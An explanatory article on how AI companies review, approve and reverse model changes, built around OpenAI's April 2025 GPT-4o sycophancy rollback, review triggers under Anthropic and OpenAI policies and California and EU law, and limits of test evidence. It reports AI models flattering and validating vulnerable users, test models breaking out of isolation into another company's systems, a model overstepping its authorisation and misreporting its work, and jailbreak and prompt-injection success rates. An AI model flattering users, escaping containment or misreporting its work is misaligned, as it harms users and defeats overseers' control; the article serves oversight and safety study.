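# Review and sign-off of changes to AI models

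## How a model change is tested, approved and reversed

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT change them constantly, and someone at the company has to decide whether to approve each change before it reaches the public. Review is the gathering and weighing of evidence for that decision. Sign-off is the recorded approval of the change by a person or body entitled to refuse it. A model change is any alteration that can shift how a deployed AI system behaves. New training does this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A company can also change the system's behavior without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), giving the model different tools, adding filters, or adjusting the software that serves it.

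OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes to the models in ChatGPT, has examples of several of these. In May 2025 the company edited GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026 it rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. That month it also shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at its Standard and Light settings, and by mistake did the same to Extended, the longest of the three. People using Extended got less reasoning time until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, twenty-five days later.

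Companies make most of the decisions behind such entries out of public view. An exception is the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. The company published two accounts of what happened, and reporters later interviewed the staff.

### The steps before launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. It came out on 2 May, a week after the release. By then, GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update involves new post-training. Engineers take a base model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals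 scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Different signals measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. Teams often test many small adjustments to this process separately and then combine them into one candidate model.

The candidate then goes to review, which includes offline evaluation: tests on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees the model. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users. The scores are only a proxy because a fixed set of prompts can reveal only the faults that its designers thought to look for.

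Hands-on checks exist partly to make up for that. Experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking with the candidate model and judge whether its answers feel helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The staff call these "vibe checks". They produce an opinion without a score, which is hard to compare with numerical results.

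Safety evaluations were the part of the process that could formally block a launch. A bad result stopped the release until someone resolved it. In the spring of 2025 these evaluations dealt mostly with direct harms that a malicious user might carry out, though OpenAI also tested the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also tested for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block launches. If a model might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also checked whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put it through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. In its account, OpenAI mentions neither of these for the April update.

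The last step was a small A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others the old. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Safety checks come before an A/B test because the test is already a small release to ordinary users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the April candidate reached this stage. They and their colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than forty current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways, and a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went on to the A/B test. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By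 then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

### Why the update flattered its users

Sycophancy in an AI model is the tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of everything else, through flattery or agreement. Sometimes this is only irritating, but an expert warned in Fortune (2025) that agreement can also reinforce a person's false beliefs about health or money. OpenAI found that, as well as praising users, the April model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

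The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI gave the most detail about an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

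A toy calculation makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the signal from user ratings, while a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI gave none.) Let the total reward be a weighted average,

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

where $P$ is the primary score, $U$ the user-rating score and $w$ the weight on user ratings. The frank reply earns more as long as $w$ stays below 3/7, or about 0.43. An adjustment that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.25 leaves it comfortably ahead, at 0.725 against 0.6. A second adjustment of the same size would look just as harmless if a team tested it alone. Put both in and $w$ is 0.5, the gushing reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model towards it. The real changes were of different kinds and cannot all have acted through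 one weight, so this shows only how harmless parts can make a harmful whole.

OpenAI hedged its diagnosis with "may" and "likely". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more firmly that teams had reviewed the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The evidence that memory contributed is weaker, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Another possible cause lies outside training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a post by the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. Neither of OpenAI's statements reports an experiment that separates these causes.

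Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He believed this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, leaves some doubt about that, because it describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how the company shapes its models in general. According to the statement, the fault was too much focus on short-term feedback.

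OpenAI tested the combined changes by putting the finished candidate, HH, through the evaluations and the A/B test, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. The lesson for a reviewer is that testing changes in combination can still miss a problem that no test is designed to detect.

### The decision to launch

Before the launch, the A/B test looked good and the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked generally good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly prohibited it and OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the test results despite the testers' concerns, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

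The lack of a sycophancy test does not fully explain the failure. Methods for such testing existed. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed such an evaluation in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler (2025), who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had tests for sycophancy but asked what they would have shown. A company with such a test must still set a threshold for the score, and someone must be willing to delay a popular model that fails it.

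The A/B result also deserved less weight than it got. Part of the new training rewarded the model for the kind of answers users rate highly, and the A/B test partly measured how highly users rated its answers. A good result was therefore almost guaranteed, whether the model had become more useful or only more pleasing. The testers' discomfort was weak evidence by comparison, but they were judging the model by something other than its popularity. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks.

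Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and their article describes the fault as excessive validation and an eagerness to prolong the conversation. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel (a workplace chat group) to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts can be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing, and OpenAI concedes that it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The difference matters because the company needed a better way to detect sycophancy if the testers had only a vague unease, but a different way of deciding if they had named the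 problem and been overruled. The article's order of events places the channel before the launch, but the article gives no date for it. Still, the agreement of three employees is fair evidence that people inside the company knew what the problem was.

It is also not public who approved the update. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, and Georgetown Law lists among its open questions who authorised the release and what score the update had to reach. OpenAI did have a formal procedure for the most serious risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. But the framework covered biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the GPT-4o update, left even persuasion to the Model Spec and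 other policies. Flattery by a chatbot fell well outside these categories, and OpenAI admitted afterwards that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the risks it tracked.

### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. In its release note, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, said that, as usual, there was no official changelog. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the update's personality but admitted that it "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix. So the company's leadership knew of at least one symptom almost from the start.

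Users found the remaining problems. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Other reports were more serious. Georgetown Law's brief describes a user who wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The model congratulated the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

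OpenAI watched the early signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company made a quick change to the system prompt, which by its account removed much of the effect. But a prompt does not change the model's weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes the view of Mikhail Parakhin, formerly of Microsoft, that sycophancy from fine-tuning is in the weights and no prompt can simply switch it off. On Monday 28 April OpenAI therefore started a rollback, returning users to an earlier version. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first, overnight, and paying users were to follow during Tuesday 29 April. The rollback ended about five days after the first day of the rollout, at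 a time when some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Rolling back a model fixes a fault only if the earlier version doesn't have it. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, making it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

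The reporters found nearly fifty people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. They place these cases in a period of months when the chatbot was too agreeable, so it would be wrong to attribute them to the five days of HH. The association also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. By October 2026, at least thirteen lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

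### The promised reforms

OpenAI's first statement listed a few remedies, such as better training techniques, more evaluations and more chances for users to test models early. Willison found it thin. He much preferred the 2 May account, which he compared to a good postmortem, the kind engineers write after an outage.

OpenAI's main promise was to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to stopping a launch because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. Had this rule applied in April, it would have favoured the testers. Its weakness is that it does not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their unease is enough.

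The other promises were more routine:

- an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch;
- more weight on spot checks in the final decision;
- better offline evaluations and A/B tests, including evaluations for sycophancy;
- better measurement of whether models keep to the Model Spec;
- public notice of updates, even subtle ones, with an explanation of their known limitations.

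In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. The later models seem to flatter less. OpenAI reports that flattery fell by more than two thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Digital Trends mentions outside studies, one of them with researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, that also found newer models safer. But a company can train a better model without improving how it approves models, so these results don't show that OpenAI's approval process has improved.

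Better evidence about the approvals came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in its behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model had fallen short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it told users about the work it had done. It is hard to tell how much credit the promise of 2025 deserves, because OpenAI was under intense pressure to be careful. In the summer before the decision, its models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release.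 Holding back a flagship model after a summer of break-ins also differs from holding back a routine change of tone because a few testers dislike it, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025.

### Three jobs of a review

A review can stop a bad change, limit the damage from one that gets through, and leave a record of what the company knew and decided. Whether OpenAI's review worked depends on the purpose, because a review can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

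In April 2025 the review did not stop the change, even though the people deciding knew of doubts that might have stopped it. OpenAI did better at limiting the damage, because it was monitoring the model, could edit its prompt within hours, and had an older, though flawed, version to return to. The process went more smoothly in June 2025, when the company rolled back a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags that the checks before launch had missed. A company can't roll back a model with open weights, because anyone can download it and the company no longer controls it. Altman made this point when he postponed such a model, as the Russian site Rambler reported in *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

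OpenAI published more than it had to, but the record is still incomplete. It gives the steps, dates and reasoning but omits the approver's name, the test scores and the thresholds. Outsiders need such records for their own work. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API endpoint (the address other software uses to reach a model) twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed. Unless the provider discloses what it changed, an auditor cannot tell which system a finding describes. Forty-two state attorneys general also subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for internal records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A dated note of what the Model Behavior team objected to, what answer it got and who made the decision would settle the dispute over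 whether anyone named the problem before the launch.

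## Which changes trigger a review and which do not

OpenAI reserved its most formal review for dangers such as biological weapons, so that review did not cover the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users. A company that frequently changes its models has to decide which changes need a full safety assessment, because the assessment takes too much time and expertise to repeat for every edit to a system prompt. A trigger is a condition that sends a change to a fuller review. Companies and regulators have based triggers on how much training a model has had, how capable it seems, how long ago it was last assessed, and who is about to get access to it.

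### Anthropic drops its number

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

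Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms make a ninefold increase in effective compute. By the same arithmetic, doubling both reaches the old fourfold trigger exactly. A 1.9-fold increase in each gives only a 3.61-fold increase, which would not have triggered a review before the six months were up.

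Anthropic measured the six-month interval in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning adds to a model's abilities. The interval was therefore the same however much fine-tuning took place. But a date is hard to dispute, and the fixed interval guaranteed another review of a model that had improved in small steps.

Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six in October 2024. In a note in its public log of changes to the policy, it also admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company had a respectable reason for the extension, although doubling the interval after missing a deadline invites suspicion. It said the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. It also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out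 a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests with such gaps can miss the same dangerous ability each time they are run.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the number. Every three to six months it now publishes a Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has covered before. Each release comes with a system card, which describes the new model's abilities and test results, but not necessarily with a Risk Report. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to incorporate last-minute changes.

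This can leave a long gap between a model's release and its first appearance in a Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January with a coverage date of 1 January, then takes the full six months allowed before publishing the next. A new model of ordinary ability released on 2 January need not appear in a report until 31 July. If Anthropic withdrew the model in June, it would never have to include it, because a report only has to cover public models still deployed on its coverage date.

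Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it finds significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems), it has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway automated research. Staff may therefore use such a model for a month, or longer if the finding comes late, before outsiders can read about its risks. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

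The new rule is better in one respect, because every public model gets a regular assessment of its abilities and safeguards together. But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic decides when it applies. Although the fourfold rule was arbitrary, an outsider who knew the compute figures could in principle have detected a violation.

Both versions also focus mainly on gains in capability. But a change can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, for instance by weakening its refusals or loosening a filter. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as described or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in the next Risk Report. The public may therefore not learn of a weakened filter until months after the change.

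### OpenAI's thresholds, stages and light checks

OpenAI starts from the danger and works back to the change. Its Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment if the system has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A threshold is a described level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. In a Safeguards Report, staff set out the protections against that danger and the risk that remains. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

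- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff use it;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer fit;
- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger), with an unexpectedly significant increase in ability.

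A covered model goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group sees the results. The group can then ask for deeper work, such as red teaming by experts or studies in a biology laboratory. It also decides whether the framework covers a case when this is unclear. OpenAI may derive a new model from an existing one by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing it (quantizing means storing the weights less precisely, so that the model costs less to run). If OpenAI has already found the original to be below its "High" threshold, it ordinarily adds no safety measures to the derived model unless it has reason to believe that the model's abilities have risen significantly.

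This is sensible for most updates but hard to apply to the few that matter. OpenAI can find an unexpected increase in ability only by testing the update, but the rule is supposed to determine whether to test it.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described "light touch" evaluations that staff can run when they release an updated model or have reason to believe that its risks have materially changed. The results help them decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. Running a quick test on every update, and a more thorough one on any update it flags, is probably the best design for a company that updates its models often. OpenAI has not quite committed to this, since it says only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations. The document also does not replace the older rule in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation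 of its approach when it published the new framework.

OpenAI now also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. These reviews address a risk that a capability trigger can miss, because the same model becomes riskier when it gets access to the internet or a customer's files, even if its weights haven't changed. Later edits to a model already on general release need a different trigger, because the model has no next stage to enter.

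### "Substantially modified" in law

California's SB 53, the first US state law on the safety of frontier AI, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This section does not require developers to get the state's permission to launch.

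California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", which is missing from the list of definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must explain in their own published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to count as substantially modified, so in effect they set their own trigger.

A large developer can choose a lenient rule when it first writes its framework, but it must then comply with that framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

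The act covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Post-training can therefore bring a model under the law even if it was originally below the threshold. For example, a developer that used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on the original training and another $3 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning would reach $1.1 \times 10^{26}$. The threshold does not help in judging the size of a later change, since rewriting a system prompt uses no training compute but can change a model's behaviour immediately.

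Internal use also falls outside the trigger, because the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and has proposed a federal law that would require companies to update their system cards for models they had "substantially modified". Congress would then face the question of what counts as a substantial modification, which California left to the companies.

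The European Union has a trigger that depends on the reasons for the original approval. Developers who follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write a Model Report on the risks of each of their most capable models. OpenAI says it will reassess the risks and update the report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". Further post-training, a new use of the model within OpenAI's own products, or a serious incident could do that.

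OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The second exemption is the hardest to defend, because people may go on using the old model after the new one arrives, and the new one may not arrive, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

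The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A change counts if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance with the Act and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A provider can therefore make a later change routine by including it in that assessment.

### Approving changes in advance

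The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that contain AI seek authorisation for some changes in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they are likely to affect the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The ordinary rules apply to any other change.

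For example, a plan for software that looks for tumours in scans might let the maker retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds a stated share of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. If the FDA had authorised the software only for adults, offering it for use on children would fall outside the plan.

Such a plan is useful mainly because the maker commits to the test and the passing score before it knows the results. OpenAI had made no such commitment when it considered its testers' unease in April 2025.

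It is unclear how far the method would extend to a general chatbot. A tumour detector has one job, so its maker can list most of the ways retraining could spoil it, but nobody can do that for ChatGPT. A company could still use a plan for narrow classes of change, such as OpenAI's edit to make GPT-4o call the image generator. Staff could approve edits of that kind in advance, provided that a standard set of behaviour tests showed no significant shift. A new reward signal would be a poor candidate for advance approval because its effects can appear anywhere in the model's behaviour.

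### Ten small losses

A plan of this kind, like any rule that lets small changes through, needs a baseline for the new version. The natural choice is the version being replaced, but using it has a flaw.

Suppose a company approves a change if the new version loses no more than 2 percent against the previous one on some test, perhaps of how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. The first change leaves 98 percent of the original level. The second leaves 98 percent of that, or 96.04 percent. If ten changes in a row use up the whole allowance, the level falls to

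$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.817$$

or about 82 percent of where it began. Every reviewer has followed the rule, and the model has lost nearly a fifth of its score.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If the company compares each new version with the original and keeps the same 2 percent limit, the second change fails. With a 5 percent limit, the third fails, because three steps leave 94.1 percent.

Comparing each new version with a fixed one also makes the loss easier to distinguish from chance variation in test results. Suppose the original model passes 90 percent of a test, and the company tests each version on a fresh sample of 500 prompts. The first change lowers the true pass rate by 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such samples (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is about 2 points, so a reviewer who compares the new version only with the previous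 one could reasonably attribute a drop of that size to chance. The same is true of each of the next nine changes, which cause slightly smaller drops and bring the true pass rate to about 73.5 percent. The gap from the original is then 16.5 points, nearly seven times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Capabilities can build up gradually in the same way. Suppose four successive models each have 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. None comes near a fourfold increase over its predecessor, but the fourth has about five times the effective compute of the model that preceded all four. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have caught this increase, because the company measured growth from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. The extra analysis in its 2026 policy is a weaker safeguard here, because Anthropic compares a new model with all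 those whose relevant risks it has analysed in public, and an analysis in a system card counts. If every small release comes with such an analysis, the baseline moves up each time and the extra analysis may never be required. Anthropic then has to catch the accumulated increase in its periodic Risk Report, which it can do because the report covers the absolute level of risk.

Medical device regulation shows how small approved changes can add up. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk implant, such as a pacemaker or defibrillator, must first obtain full approval, normally based on clinical evidence. It can then change the device by applying for supplements to that approval, many of which require no new trials in patients. After decades of such changes, a cardiac implant on sale today can be dozens of supplements removed from the device the FDA first examined. Even if each change was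 reasonable, the evidence from patients can come from a very different device with the same approval number.

A fixed baseline also has problems. The original model may have been bad. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was sycophantic too, and comparing later models with it would have made them look better than they were. A company will also sometimes want a change that lowers an old score, for example when it decides that a model refuses too many harmless requests. It then needs a new baseline. The company should review that decision separately, because if it resets the baseline whenever a model fails, it is again comparing each version only with the last. A baseline also can't reveal problems with a quality that nobody measures, as happened with the combined changes in GPT-4o.

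### Changes that went round the review

All these rules work only if a change reaches someone who will apply them. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, several changes did not. Its chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, so its failures are unusually public.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

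Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. It removed the old code and said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse.

According to xAI, none of the three incidents came from retraining the model, so a trigger based on training compute would have missed them all. The measures xAI promised in May suited that month's failure, because publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction and mandatory review makes it harder for one employee to insert one. But both measures apply to edits to the prompt, and in July the instructions arrived through another part of the software. A rule against unreviewed changes has to cover every route by which text can reach the model.

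Some changes are accidental, so nobody submits them for review. For example, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's Extended reasoning time by mistake. Only regular comparison of the live system with the approved settings would find such a change quickly.

A company can also decide that a release does not need a full public account. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was consistent with OpenAI's commitment to publish its Preparedness results for "major deployments". OpenAI may still have run the tests, but without a system card, outsiders lacked the evidence to check whether GPT-4.1 was in fact not a frontier model.

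The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a change slips in after the assessment. Boeing had given the aircraft a new flight-control function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Engineers assessed its dangers when it could move the tail only slightly. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail much further, but some of the officials responsible for approving the aircraft kept working from the earlier description. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing 346 people.

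The change to MCAS increased how far it could move the tail, a limit on which the safety assessment depended. Its name and purpose stayed the same, so a list of the aircraft's functions would not have shown the change. OpenAI has adopted a practice that could catch this kind of change. When it accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. The limit on tail movement would have been an obvious entry in a similar record for MCAS, and raising that limit would have reopened the assessment.

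## What the evidence before reviewers can and cannot show

When a change triggers a full review, the reviewers receive a file of evidence. For a frontier model, it usually contains tests of the model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards, reports from people who tried to make it misbehave, and data from early use. Increasingly, it also contains a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on the evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies keep the full files private but publish summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, is a recent example.

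### What a model can do and what it does

A capability test measures the most a model can do, so that reviewers know which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks is called Critical, and Astra was the company's first model to reach it. OpenAI explained before the launch that a model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

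Success on a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reports that the policies share an intention to draw out a model's full ability so that tests don't underestimate it. Refusals can also hide ability, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has trained to answer any request, however harmful.

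A behaviour test measures what the finished model does. Anthropic tested both ability and behaviour when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself, and the finished model refused the tasks. The lack of ability would reassure a reviewer even if users found a way round the refusals. If a later model has the ability, reviewers will have to rely much more on its refusals.

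A model's score on a behaviour test may not show how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from difficult real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and runs them without the safeguards that surround the model in use. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The scores are more useful for comparing models, and OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations.

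### Attacks on the model and its safeguards

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which targets particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks and judge how much the model helps. For GPT-5, a panel of experts tested a helpful-only model on their own biological scenarios and scored how useful its guidance would be to a novice and to an expert. Those scores are evidence about the model's capability. A successful red-team attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed. If every attack fails, the reviewer learns only that these attackers found no way past the safeguards in the time they had.

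Comparisons between models can also mislead. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do worse, as OpenAI acknowledges. Choosing prompts this way can create a very large gap between equally robust models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail against a random 5 percent of attacks. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model and try them on both, the old model resists none and the new one resists 95 percent. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, which helps to show that Astra did more than learn the attacks it trained on, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

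OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers talk to the model and adapt to its answers. This is a better comparison because the attackers can look for each model's own weaknesses. When attackers get $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all $n$.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, where a web page or other outside material contains instructions meant to hijack the model, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. Failures therefore fell about eighteenfold. But if every attempt has an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

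$$1 - 0.9979^{100} \approx 0.19$$

and with 1,000 attempts it is about 0.88. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer.

The jailbreak tests cover only the model's own refusals. In use, Astra also has classifiers, separate programs that screen for harmful requests and answers, and a reviewer needs tests of the whole system to know how much protection the classifiers add. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and a classifier gives the correct combined rate only if their failures are independent. In that case, if the model complies with 1 attack in 100 and the classifier misses 1 in 100, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if the disguise that gets an attack past the model also gets it past the classifier half the time, 1 attack in 200 gets through.

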